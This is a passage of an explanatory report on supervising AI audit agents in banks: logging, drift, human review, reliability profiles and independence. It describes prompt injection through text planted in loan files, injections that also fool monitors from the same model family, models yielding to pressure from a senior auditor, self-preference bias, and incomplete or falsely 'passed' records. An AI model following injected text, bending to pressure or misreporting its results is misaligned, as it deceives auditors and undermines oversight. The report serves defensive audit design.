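The log must also be complete, and agreement between runs does not prove that it is. In another experiment, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The records still agreed perfectly because the same calls were missing from each. A check for the names of required tools caught only half of the altered records. Comparing the altered records with a separate record made by the software that ran the tools caught all of them. This is another reason to compare the agent's own record with the system log.

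### When the agent's answers change

Even with everything stored, a new run may give different answers, and the risk is greatest where the model reads documents. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), models wrote database queries consistently at a low randomness setting, but only 25 to 75% of their answers based on retrieved documents stayed the same. In the loan test, variation is therefore more likely to come from how the agent reads the files than from how it queries the ledger.

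Suppose the auditors run the agent three times on the same 500 loans, and one loan passes twice and fails once. The disagreement shows that the file is hard to read or that the rule is unclear. Instead of accepting the majority result, the auditors should mark the loan "cannot determine", keep all three results and give the file to a person. If the results change for many loans, they should look for an ambiguous definition before they use any of the results. Loans whose results never change still need the other checks, since the agent may make the same mistake every time.

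After a model update, the auditors need to run the old and new models on files whose answers they already know. This reference set could include planted errors, ordinary sound loans and difficult loans that auditors have settled, such as loan 7904. The auditors compare the results loan by loan, because both models might report 140 exceptions in total but disagree about 20 of them.

A small difference in the number of errors caught is weak evidence that one model is better. Suppose the new model catches 4 planted errors that the old one missed, but misses 2 that the old one caught. Two equally good models that disagreed on 6 errors would split at least this unevenly about two times in three. The 2 new misses are still worth reading, because they may reveal a kind of approval that the new model handles badly.

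The auditors should run this comparison before the provider retires the old model, and keep the old model's result for every loan in the reference set. Providers may switch models without notice, as one did in Xi's tests. If that happened halfway through the 10,000 loans, it would be safest to test the new model on the reference set and then rerun all 10,000, so that the working paper does not mix results from two models.

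When auditors rerun the audit on last year's frozen files for a follow-up, a new model may flag a loan that the old one passed. If a person confirms that the loan broke the rule, the bank has found an exception that last year's audit missed.

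## How people supervise audit agents

An auditor can supervise an agent by approving each step before the agent takes it, by reviewing the results before anyone uses them, or by watching the run with the power to stop it. Banks usually call approval and review "human in the loop", and watching "human on the loop". The OCC adopted both terms in November 2026, in a framework for its examiners. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a person on the loop needs both the authority to intervene and the practical ability to do so. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI in general.)

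### Which steps need which supervision

Auditors would learn almost nothing from approving every step, although it sounds like the strictest arrangement, because a request to look up a limit looks the same whether or not the agent has misread the file. The approvals would also take a long time. In the loan test, the agent makes at least four tool calls per loan, so 10,000 loans would need at least 40,000 approvals, or 111 hours of work at ten seconds each.

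Approval makes more sense for the few steps that have effects outside the audit team or change the test itself. If the agent drafts an email telling an officer that loan 3377 is an exception, a person should read it before it is sent, because nobody can unsend it and it would alert the officer if he or she is under investigation.

| Audit step | If the agent gets it wrong | Can the bank undo it? | Supervision |
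|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files, extracting dates | A draft contains a wrong row | Yes, by rerunning the test | Watch the run |
| Test results and exception lists | An officer faces a false accusation, or a bad loan passes | Yes, until someone relies on them | Review before use |
| Draft findings and ratings | A manager repairs the wrong weakness | Mostly, until the report goes out | Review before use |
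| Changes to the test's definitions | Thousands of results may change | Yes, at the cost of a new run | Approve first |
| Messages to staff, customers or outsiders | Confidential information gets out | No | Approve first |

If an audit agent wrongly passes a bad loan, the mistake does no harm while it is still in a draft. But once the audit committee has relied on the result, the bad loan may go unnoticed until the next audit of business lending, which could be years away. The bank could rerun the test sooner, but it has no reason to unless someone doubts the result.

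The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025) reports similar views from interviews with 22 business process specialists. They said that agents could prepare data on their own but that people should oversee critical decisions, though none of them had practical experience with such agents.

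Watching a run and reviewing its results catch different errors. A misread date looks normal on a dashboard. But if the agent skips the 12 loans from the leasing company, every row in the working paper may be right, and only someone comparing the totals would notice the gap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors. But Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent's unexpected actions can be difficult to spot in real time and that the problems can compound.

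### Limits set before the run

Nobody watches an overnight run closely, so software has to enforce most of the limits on the agent. The model may fail to follow an instruction not to change any records, but if the agent has read-only access to the loan files, it cannot change them. It needs permission to add rows to the working paper, but not to delete them.

An agent with read-only access can still read too much, so the bank also has to limit its access to what the test requires, a principle known as least privilege. The agent's credentials should expire when the run is due to end. Otherwise, an agent nobody uses may still be able to open every business loan file a year later.

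Caps on time and spending limit the cost of a run that goes wrong. Suppose a trial on 50 loan files costs €15. At that rate, 10,000 files should cost about €3,000, so the department might cap the run at €4,500 and allow at most 20 tool calls per file. If the run reaches the spending cap after 8,000 files, the other 2,000 need the label "not tested". A template that fills empty rows with "pass" would falsely report that those files had passed.

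The agent also needs rules for when to stop and ask a person. Some problems affect only one file. If an approval refers to a document outside the agent's permitted folders, the agent should ask for access and move on to the next loan. If a file contains text addressed to the software, such as an instruction to mark the loan as approved, an auditor should see it that day, because someone may be trying to hide a bad loan. Other problems, such as a mismatch between the loan list and the ledger, should stop the whole run.

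The person watching a run needs a stop button that works even if the agent does not respond. When the button is pressed, ordinary software should cancel the agent's credentials and save the finished rows and a record of where the run stopped. The department should test the button in advance.

### Agent reliability profiles

A bank can write all of these limits into its policies but enforce few of them in its systems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a standard document that states an agent's limits in a form others can test. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. The paper is a working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons. It lists "internal audit support" among 52 possible uses of agents in finance, but gives no profile for it.

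A profile covers one agent as a bank has actually set it up, with its model, tools, access and owner, rather than a vendor's product. It defines the agent's scope as

$$S = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

where $T$ is the level of autonomy, $O$ is the setting the agent works in, $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the actions it may and may not take, and $C$ is the set of controls around it. The bank claims that the agent works reliably within that scope, and claims nothing about what happens outside it. The levels of autonomy are:

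- T0: the agent only reads or suggests, and a person does the task.
- T1: it helps with single actions, each of which a person starts.
- T2: it carries out a task in several steps, and a person approves every material action.
- T3: it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.
- T4: it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces, and a person hears about problems afterwards.

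An agent whose limits nobody has specified is rated U, for "unprofiled", and the bank has to fix this or formally accept it as a high risk. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, ranging from reading a record to creating further agents, mainly by how hard they are to undo. They also list 55 controls, including read-only access, a tested kill switch, and budgets for steps, time and money.

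One of the two worked examples is an agent at T2 that investigates alerts about possible money laundering. It may read case data, query transactions, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, which an analyst has to approve. It is not allowed to close a case, contact the customer, freeze an account or file a report with the authorities. The profile also sets minimum conditions that the agent must meet however good its average performance is, such as inventing no facts in the narrative. The profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, the tools or the controls change materially.

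Evidence for a profile has three levels. At Level 1, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own systems, for instance by trying to provoke a prohibited action. At Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest level reached by any part of the scope, so if an assessor has tested the controls but the bank has only asserted the level of autonomy, the profile stays at Level 1.

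To test a claim that an agent is T2, the bank checks how long people take to approve the agent's proposals and how often they edit or reject them. An auditor who clears 593 loans in a four-hour afternoon, for example, spends about 24 seconds on each. If the log shows that people accept proposals by reflex, the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings. The bank can also put wrong proposals in the queue, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewer catches.

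Auditors review every file that a bank's loan-testing agent flags but only a sample of those it passes, so the agent effectively closes thousands of files by itself. The bank might describe the agent as T2 because auditors see every flag, but it is closer to the draft's example of T3, a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts and escalates the rest.

This rule about reflexive approval is the most useful part of the proposal because it judges supervision by what people do. It is unproven, and Hsu and colleagues say the thresholds need field testing. They also say reviewers need protection from having the logs used to punish them. Banks also have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and at the two lower levels they assess their own work.

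### What 148 hours of review buys

Suppose, as in the earlier error table, that 100 of the 10,000 loans broke the rule and the agent flagged 95 of them. If auditors spend 15 minutes on each of the 293 loans the agent flagged in total, and on each of 300 randomly chosen loans that it passed, the review takes about 148 hours. Testing 60 loans entirely by hand, at 2.5 hours each, takes 150 hours.

| | Reviewing the agent's work | Testing by hand |
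|---|---|---|
| Loans a person looks at | 593 | 60 |
| What the person reads | Mostly the pages the agent cited | The whole file |
| Real exceptions found | Up to 95 | 0.6 on average |
| If the random sample is clean | Fewer than about 1% of passes are wrong | Fewer than about 5% of all loans broke the rule |

The agent is far better value for finding exceptions. The manual test has a 55% chance of finding none, but it gives the auditor 60 complete files to read, and so a chance to notice that the same valuer priced every building.

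The comparison depends heavily on the figure of 15 minutes per loan. At half an hour per loan, the review would take almost 300 hours. Fifteen minutes may be enough to resolve a flag, because the agent has pointed to a specific problem, but it is less likely to be enough for a pass. An auditor who opens only the cited page could miss an amendment like the one in loan 7904. The 1% limit therefore covers only errors that a quick look can reveal.

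In the 75 hours it takes to check 300 passes, auditors could instead fully test 30. If they found no errors in those 30, they could rule out only an error rate above about 10%, but they would have looked for every kind of error. A sensible plan would divide the time between many quick checks and a few full tests.

### How well reviewers catch errors

Some regulators doubt that a human reviewer makes an AI system safe. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board consider it more important to retain overall accountability.

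*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people who rely too much on automated advice make two kinds of error. They follow wrong advice, and they miss problems that the software did not flag. An auditor could therefore leave a sound loan on the exception list or a bad loan among those that passed.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

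The direction of the error can also matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the student's five answers were right, and the fair grade was either 8 or 2. When the proposed grade was too low, teachers who believed an AI had set it chose grades that were on average 1.59 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.39 points for those who believed a colleague had set it. After statistical adjustment, the AI group's error was 22% larger. When the proposed grade was too high, it made no significant difference whether teachers believed an AI or a colleague had set it.

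Flagging a loan as an exception is like giving a harsh grade, so auditors who deferred to the agent as the teachers did would leave too many false flags in place. If they accepted one in five of the agent's 198 false flags, about 40 sound loans would remain on the list with the 95 real exceptions, and 30% of the list would be wrong. The teachers who deferred most were younger, highly educated and confident with technology, and a bank might well choose such people first to work with agents.

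*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closer to the work of supervising an agent. In the study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Many missed the silent defects yet were highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not reveal the fault, and some misread the evidence when they had it. In the loan test, a generic check would confirm that page 22 exists and has a signature.

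People are also less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so takes extra effort, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If an auditor can accept a result with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn it, the bank is encouraging auditors to agree. It should ask for a short reason in both cases.

Some professionals make the opposite mistake and give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists underweighted them. The paper concludes that, unless training can correct such mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a person alone or to the AI alone than to a person with AI assistance. According to an article for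 the Illinois CPA Society (2026), experienced auditors discounted good advice that relied heavily on AI, partly because it made their expertise seem obsolete. A reviewer who reacted this way to the loan agent might dismiss real exceptions.

The evidence for over-reliance is weaker for experts doing familiar work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) is more favourable to human approval, based on 280 runs of an AI system for social science research. It counts a run as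 a success if the person in charge spots a design flaw and refuses to publish, which would also be a fair way to score audit reviewers.

Reviewers also miss errors in people's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 peer reviewers of scientific papers found, on average, 2.6 of nine major errors. A bank therefore doesn't know how much safer a human reviewer makes an audit agent until it measures the effect.

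### Remedies for over-reliance

One way to reduce deference to the agent is to have reviewers decide before they see its answer. Clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion first were more likely to defer to it, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. But an auditor who tests a loan without the agent's answer needs the full 2.5 hours, so the agent saves no time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can also become a formality, or make people more attached to a wrong first opinion. Blind tests are best kept for a small share of the loans.

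Another approach is to make checking easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. On loan 7904, such a display might show the assumption that the officer's limit applies only to the increase. An auditor who knew the lending policy could reject that at once, but one who didn't might find it plausible.

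Warning people about AI errors helps a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. Both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. Megalokonomou, who worked on the teacher experiment, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to fail. The team is developing training to show them this, but short courses for the peer reviewers brought only modest improvements. More time per file may not help, since the studies in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) have mixed results on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation.

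What a supervisor says may matter more. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which auditors who thought their data tool was sophisticated made biased judgements. The bias disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had not been sensitive enough to signs of misstatement. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments that tested a different approach for auditors who trust AI too little, in which some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills before working on a case. A bank would need to know which problem it had before choosing an approach.

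A bank can test its reviewers by planting wrong results among the ones they check. Twenty planted results would add about five hours to the 148 hours. If a reviewer caught 10 of them, the true catch rate would probably lie between 27% and 73%. That range is wide, but even at 73% the reviewer would miss more than a quarter of wrong results. The planted results should include both false flags and wrong passes, because a reviewer may be good at catching only one kind.

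Replacing the human reviewer with a second agent still leaves the problem of how much to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of other models' drafts. In almost every review, it checked either nothing or everything, depending on the costs its instructions gave for checking and for errors. In all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A bank using such a reviewer should set the number of checks itself.

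### Managing an agent and training auditors

Managing an agent is in some ways like managing a junior auditor. Someone assigns the work, explains the rule, checks the result and sends back what is wrong. American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge* quotes the consultant Andy Winskill, who recommends sampling an agent's output almost daily and recalibrating the agent when its performance drifts. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America executive, would have the team's manager share the job of managing agents with the people who built them.

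A performance review can measure an audit agent's work better than most people's. The department can count how many planted errors the agent catches, how many sound loans it flags, how often it returns "cannot determine", and how often repeated runs agree. BNY's managers already track volume and approval rates, but they can learn little about missed exceptions from those figures. No score shows whether the agent would have mentioned something outside its instructions, as a good junior auditor might.

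Feedback also works differently for an agent than for a junior auditor. A junior who learns why loan 7904 is an exception may recognise a related problem in a mortgage audit next year. The loan agent applies the lesson only if someone adds it to its instructions or stored notes. That creates a new version of the test, so recalibrating the agent daily during a run is a bad idea. An agent's misunderstanding can affect all 10,000 loans, while a junior's affects only the files that person handles. A correction to the agent can also reach all the loans, after a new run.

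The number of agents one person can manage depends on how much of the agents' output needs judgement. In a hypothetical case from American Banker, a manager who once had 300 people now has 30 people and 200 agents. If the manager alone checked every agent daily, an eight-hour day would allow 2.4 minutes for each. If the 30 people shared the checks, they could spend over an hour on each agent but would have no time for other work. For audit, hours of review are a more useful measure than the number of agents. An auditor who works 1,500 hours a year could review about ten tests the size of the loan test, regardless of how many agents ran them.

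Those reviewers need skills they used to learn by doing the tests. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, point out that auditors develop judgement on the job, starting with early-career tasks that are especially suited to automation. They predict that moving from preparing work to reviewing it will make auditors less motivated and so worsen their judgement on later tasks. They plan to test this by having auditors either assess a bank's allowance for loan losses themselves or prompt an AI to do it, but have not yet reported results.

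Some auditors in the University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* are concerned about over-reliance on AI and a possible loss of skills. Seethamraju and Hecimovic found that audit firms were prepared to respond with controlled use of AI tools and extra training for early-career staff. Their study is qualitative, so it is better evidence of what firms intend than of whether these measures work.

One practical solution in the loan test is that junior auditors could do the 30 full tests of passed loans, working from the file and the written rule without seeing the agent's answer. Somebody has to do those tests anyway. Each junior would then compare their results with the agent's and explain any difference to a senior auditor. The department should add some difficult files with known answers, because 30 random passes might all be straightforward, and a junior who has read only straightforward files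 will not be ready to review another loan like 7904.

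## Whether an audit agent can be independent

An auditor who checks an agent's results also needs to know who could have influenced them. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines independence as the audit function's freedom from conditions that may impair its ability to do its work without bias. Mostly that means the people it audits don't control it. Objectivity is an "unbiased mental attitude" in the individual auditor. A department can have one without the other. An auditor who reports directly to the audit committee may still go easy on a friend in lending, and an unbiased auditor may work for someone who edits the report.

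A bank can define "independent" and "objective" in ways it can test, even though it can't inspect an agent for a mental attitude. An agent is independent if nobody in the audited department can change its instructions, tools, data, model or logs, or stop it from running. It is objective if the same facts produce the same result, regardless of who approved the loan or who asks about it.

Objectivity in this sense is easier to test in an agent than in a human auditor, who would remember the files when given them a second time. The auditors could copy 500 loan files, replace the name of the head of business lending in the copies with that of an unknown officer, leave the approval limit unchanged, and have the agent run the test on both sets. Some results may differ between any two runs, so they would also have the agent test the unaltered files twice. If changing the name changes more results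 than repeating the test does, the name is affecting the outcome.

### No career, no friends and the same test every time

The usual argument that agents are more objective than people holds up well in parts. An agent has no career or friends, and it applies the same test every time. A human auditor may hope for a job in the lending business or have lunch with the people whose files they audit, and probably reads the sixtieth file less carefully than the first.

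An audit agent has no career to protect, but the people it works for do. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on an investment. In half the trials, the company was about to miss the profit target for its chief executive's $250,000 bonus, and cutting the investment would close the gap. All the models were told to be objective. When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive cut an extra 8.1% of the budget on average, compared with an extra 4.3% for models reporting to an outside audit firm.

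The difference between those two figures could be due to chance. A follow-up with four models gives stronger evidence that the reporting line matters. All four reported to the chief executive. The extra cut was 12.2% of the budget when the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2% when it was another executive's. The models in the main study were mostly small or old, and three of the eight showed no significant response to the chief executive's bonus.

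Telling the model about the specific conflict helped most. Instructing it not to let the bonus influence the recommendation reduced the extra cut from 9.7% to 1.9%, while a general reminder to consider all stakeholders made almost no difference. A bank could tell its loan agent to disregard the clean result its manager gave the same control last year, but that manager may well write the agent's instructions.

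Newer models are good at resisting open pressure from the audited side. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine current models on estimating balances, such as an allowance for bad debts, for an external auditor. Management explained a $1.1 million shortfall with two items of equal size, but the documents supported only one, so the right estimate lay halfway. After a model gave that figure, someone objected without offering new evidence. The table gives the share of trials in which the six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then changed their estimates by more than a small amount.

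| Who objected | Moved down after "too high" | Moved up after "too low" |
|---|---|---|
| The partner in charge of the audit | 2% | 25% |
| A colleague | 1% | 19% |
| The client's chief financial officer | 0% | 4% |
| Nobody (the model only had to confirm or revise) | 0% | 4% |

The client had no measurable influence on these models, but people inside the audit firm could push the estimate up. A higher allowance is wrong if the evidence doesn't support it, even if it looks prudent. In a bank, an agent with the same tendency might report sound loans as exceptions because the head of audit expected more exceptions.

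Two of the three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own machines, were much more likely to change their estimates when challenged. When the partner called the estimate too high, Gemma 4 31B lowered it in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48. A bank that switched to such a small model to keep its loan files in-house could make its audits somewhat less objective without noticing.

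Wang also had the objector hint at a career benefit for the human auditor. Models gave way in 3.5% of those trials, compared with 13% when the objector added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Most models referred the matter to someone senior if the client hinted at a job. If the partner hinted at a promotion, OpenAI's models referred it in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

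These were single, polite messages, and the documents made the right answer fairly plain, but a manager in a bank can keep asking. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the feedback loops and reconsideration steps in agent systems made models more likely to agree with the user than a single exchange did. A useful rule for the loan test would be that a result may change only if the agent cites a page it had overlooked or misread, or an approved change to a definition.

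The evidence on whether friendship would bias an agent is also fairly favourable. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models wrote nearly 10,000 reviews of research papers, and the author's identity hardly affected the scores. But the models found only a small fraction of the 145 errors planted in the papers, and an agent that misses most errors is not much use to an audit committee, even if it is impartial.

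Bias can also arise without a friendship or an interest. Willig and Schreyer warn that it can come from a model's training data or design choices. For example, if the loan agent reads printed German better than handwritten Italian, it will return "cannot determine" more often for branches with more handwritten Italian documents, and auditors will visit those branches more often.

Agents don't always apply the same test in the same way, because they vary between runs. Even consistent testing doesn't help if the lending department supplied a slanted definition of "signed", which one auditor in a team of ten might have objected to. Current models are probably less easily swayed by an audited manager's arguments than many people would be, as long as the manager has no access to the agent's instructions, its data or the machine it runs on.

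### An agent on the technology department's platform

Most banks would run an audit agent on their existing AI platform, which the technology department or a business department operates. This is cheaper than a separate system, and the security checks are already done. But the platform's administrators may be able to read the audit team's instructions, swap the model, edit the logs or cancel the agent's credentials. If the department that operates the platform is being audited, it controls the auditor's tools. Even without bad faith, a routine update to a content filter could stop the agent from opening certain files.

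Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. $P$ is for who controls the auditor, $S$ is for how few technical components the auditor and the auditee share, and $E$ is for who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

$$g = \min(P, S, E)$$

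An audit that relies on logs the platform's operator could rewrite scores 1 for evidence, which caps its overall grade at 1 even if the chief audit executive reports directly to the board. The control scale fits internal audit less well. It goes from a second team in the same reporting line to a separate organisation that the auditee pays, and internal audit falls between the two because it has its own reporting line but the same employer as the auditee.

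The usual safeguard is separate administration. The audit department gets its own area of the platform, with its own administrators, credentials and encryption keys. The technology department keeps the servers running but cannot open that area. The audit department then needs at least two people who can administer the system, so that one can cover when the other is away, and a small department may not have them. These administrators also have to test every update themselves.

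A cheaper measure protects only the logs. When a run ends, software computes a short digital fingerprint of the log and sends it to someone outside the bank, such as the external auditor. The fingerprint reveals later edits, because an edited log no longer matches it, but it can't show whether the original log was true.

Even with separate administration, the technology department still controls the network and the machines the platform runs on. When auditing the platform itself, the team should work on another system or test by hand. Switching systems is easier if the team's tools follow an open standard and are portable. Willig and Schreyer favour open standards partly because they let public auditors keep control of their own analysis.

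### Two agents that use the same model

If the lending department has an agent that checks approvals before each payout, and the audit agent that tests this control uses the same underlying model, the two agents are likely to make the same mistakes. The audit agent may also overrate the other agent's written work, because models tend to favour text they could have written themselves.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how far models favour their own work, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. When work had failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to mark it as passed if it was their own. GPT-5 had the largest bias. In the coding tests it was about 20 times as likely to do this, but it judged 97% of all criteria there correctly, so it made few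 such mistakes. Most models also favoured work from their own model family on those tests. A vote among five models reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Hiding the author's name may do little to reduce bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8% of the bias. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), where ten models judged material with no writing style to recognise, self-preference disappeared in blind tests. It returned when the work was labelled as the judge's own, even falsely.

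The difference may arise because models respond to familiar style and reasoning as well as to labels. If so, an audit agent that runs on the same model as the lending agent would tend to accept the lending agent's fluent explanation. The audit agent should therefore get the loan file without the lending agent's name or explanation, and reach its own result before the two agents' results are compared.

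Using a different model helps less than one might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied pairs of models judging whether claims were true, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share depended more on how often each model was wrong than on how different the two models were.

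Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that one model had written. One review by that model and one by a strong model from another developer together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strong model did about as well as the mixed pair, so its quality may explain the gain. A cheap model from a different developer was no better than the original. A bank choosing a second model should therefore give accuracy priority over difference from the first model.

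The second model requires another supplier, another security approval and another round of planted errors, and the loan files go to one more company. Adding it also doesn't give either agent the bank's rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar point about software review, arguing that using a different model makes errors less alike, but the model still needs a written description of what the code should do to check the code against. In the loan test, the agents need the lending policy and the ledger for the same purpose. If neither agent has the policy on amended loans, both may reach the same wrong conclusion about loan 7904.

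Gorbett and colleagues suggest a simple check that can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. The auditors ask each agent separately whether the approval came before the payout, and then whether it did not. If both agents say yes to both questions, they share an error. The check can't reveal cases where both agents consistently choose the wrong answer.

### An audit team that reviews its own agent

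The audit team that built the loan agent wrote its definitions, chose its tools and probably told the audit committee that the project was going well. If the same team then reviews the agent, it has a reason to be satisfied. Even an impartial team could miss its own mistakes. Suppose the team misread the lending policy and believes that the officer's limit applies only to the increase in an amended loan. That mistake will be in the agent's instructions and in the test's planted errors and answer key. The agent could then score 100% on the test and still be wrong about every amended loan.

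Splitting the team into builders and reviewers catches careless mistakes, but both groups still answer to the chief audit executive who backed the agent. An outside reviewer can check the agent more independently, especially one who works from the lending policy and plants new errors without seeing the agent's instructions. This is expensive because the reviewer has to test some files in full. The bank also has to let an outsider read confidential files.

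The outsider may want to be hired again, and may also sell audit agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale grades an auditor higher if someone other than the auditee appoints and pays them. A bank can come slightly closer to that arrangement at almost no cost by having the audit committee choose the reviewer. Even then, the review covers only the version of the agent that existed at the time. If the team changes the definition of "signed" a month later, someone other than the person who made the change should decide whether the review still counts.

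The same difficulty can arise if the loan agent works well, because the lending department may ask for a copy to catch late approvals before payout. Audit would then have designed a control that it has to test next year. Lending could instead build its own agent from the policy, which would duplicate some work but leave audit free to criticise the result.

### Text in the audited files

The audited department wrote much of the loan file that the agent has to read. A language model receives both its instructions and the file as text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but models don't do so reliably, so the agent can follow a sentence in the file as if it were an instruction. This problem is known as prompt injection.

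An audit agent can accidentally take instructions from the documents it audits. Suppose a cover sheet contains an instruction for credit staff to treat a loan as approved if nobody objects within five days. A human auditor would read this as a description of how the bank lends, and quite possibly report it as a finding. The agent might follow the instruction and pass the loan. Someone who wanted to hide a bad loan could also write such text on purpose.

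The audited department can influence the test through text in the files that the agent is supposed to open. Administering the audit team's platform separately can't prevent this, because the department doesn't need access to the platform. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that an agent can be steered this way even when the people who control it are fully independent.

The best protection is to take as little as possible from the file. If the dates, amounts and limits all come directly from the bank's systems, no model needs to read the file for them. But the bank has to build and maintain a connection to each system, and audit has to get permission to use it. Even then, the data may be wrong if the lending department controls one of those systems. A model also still has to read the approvals that exist only on paper or in scanned memos.

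For those documents, the department can limit the damage. The model that reads a file should return only a few fields, such as a date, a name and a page, and ordinary software should check the name against the list of officers. Each file should get a new session, so that text in one can't affect how the model reads the next. A misleading sentence could then spoil one row of the working paper but not the whole run.

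That row could still be a false pass, and a second agent may not catch it. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that when text hijacks one agent, it also tends to work on a monitor from the same model family. The auditors can include harmless examples of such text among their planted errors to measure how often it changes the results. But this tests only the kinds of text they thought of, so people still need to read some of the passed files.

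### Who audits the audit agent

Internal auditors have begun to audit their banks' AI systems. In *Bank strengthens oversight of 1,000+ AI initiatives without slowing innovation*, the consultancy Grant Thornton describes helping the internal audit team of an unnamed global bank with the team's first audit to cover AI from development to decommissioning. The audit tested about 40 governance requirements in seven areas. The team also wanted to be able to assess risks specific to agents, including excessive permissions, manipulated instructions and poor audit evidence.

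Grant Thornton says the bank's auditors are now better prepared for "future agentic AI audits", which suggests that most of the work on agents was still to come. The consultancy is advertising its services, and it doesn't report any weaknesses that the audit found or mention whether the audit team uses agents itself.

If internal audit uses AI agents, they belong on the bank's list of AI systems like any others, and internal audit can't credibly be the only department to examine them. The practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed also treated auditing agents as systems that need their own maintenance and evaluation. The bank's model risk team, which is part of the second line, could examine them. Its staff know how models fail and would probably find technical faults that auditors miss. But internal audit also audits the model risk team, so each would have a reason to be lenient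 with the other.

Someone from outside therefore has to check the agent from time to time. The IIA already defines an audit function's quality programme to include external assessments, and an assessor or a supervisor could test the agent with errors they have devised themselves. In the United States, however, this outside check may be getting weaker. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reports risk managers' warnings that internal auditors are taking over work from supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. If a supervisor relies on internal audit's report and that report relies on an agent, the supervisor and internal audit may both miss the agent's errors.

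Adding a second agent to audit the first doesn't solve the independence problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what share of an agent's faults a conventional internal audit would catch using a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the supplier's logs. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses would have the same cause as the first agent's, and that the human team would have a 60% chance of reporting a fault. On those assumptions, the audit would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure is only illustrative because the inputs are assumed, but for half the types of fault they considered, the audit would find nothing whatever those two values were.

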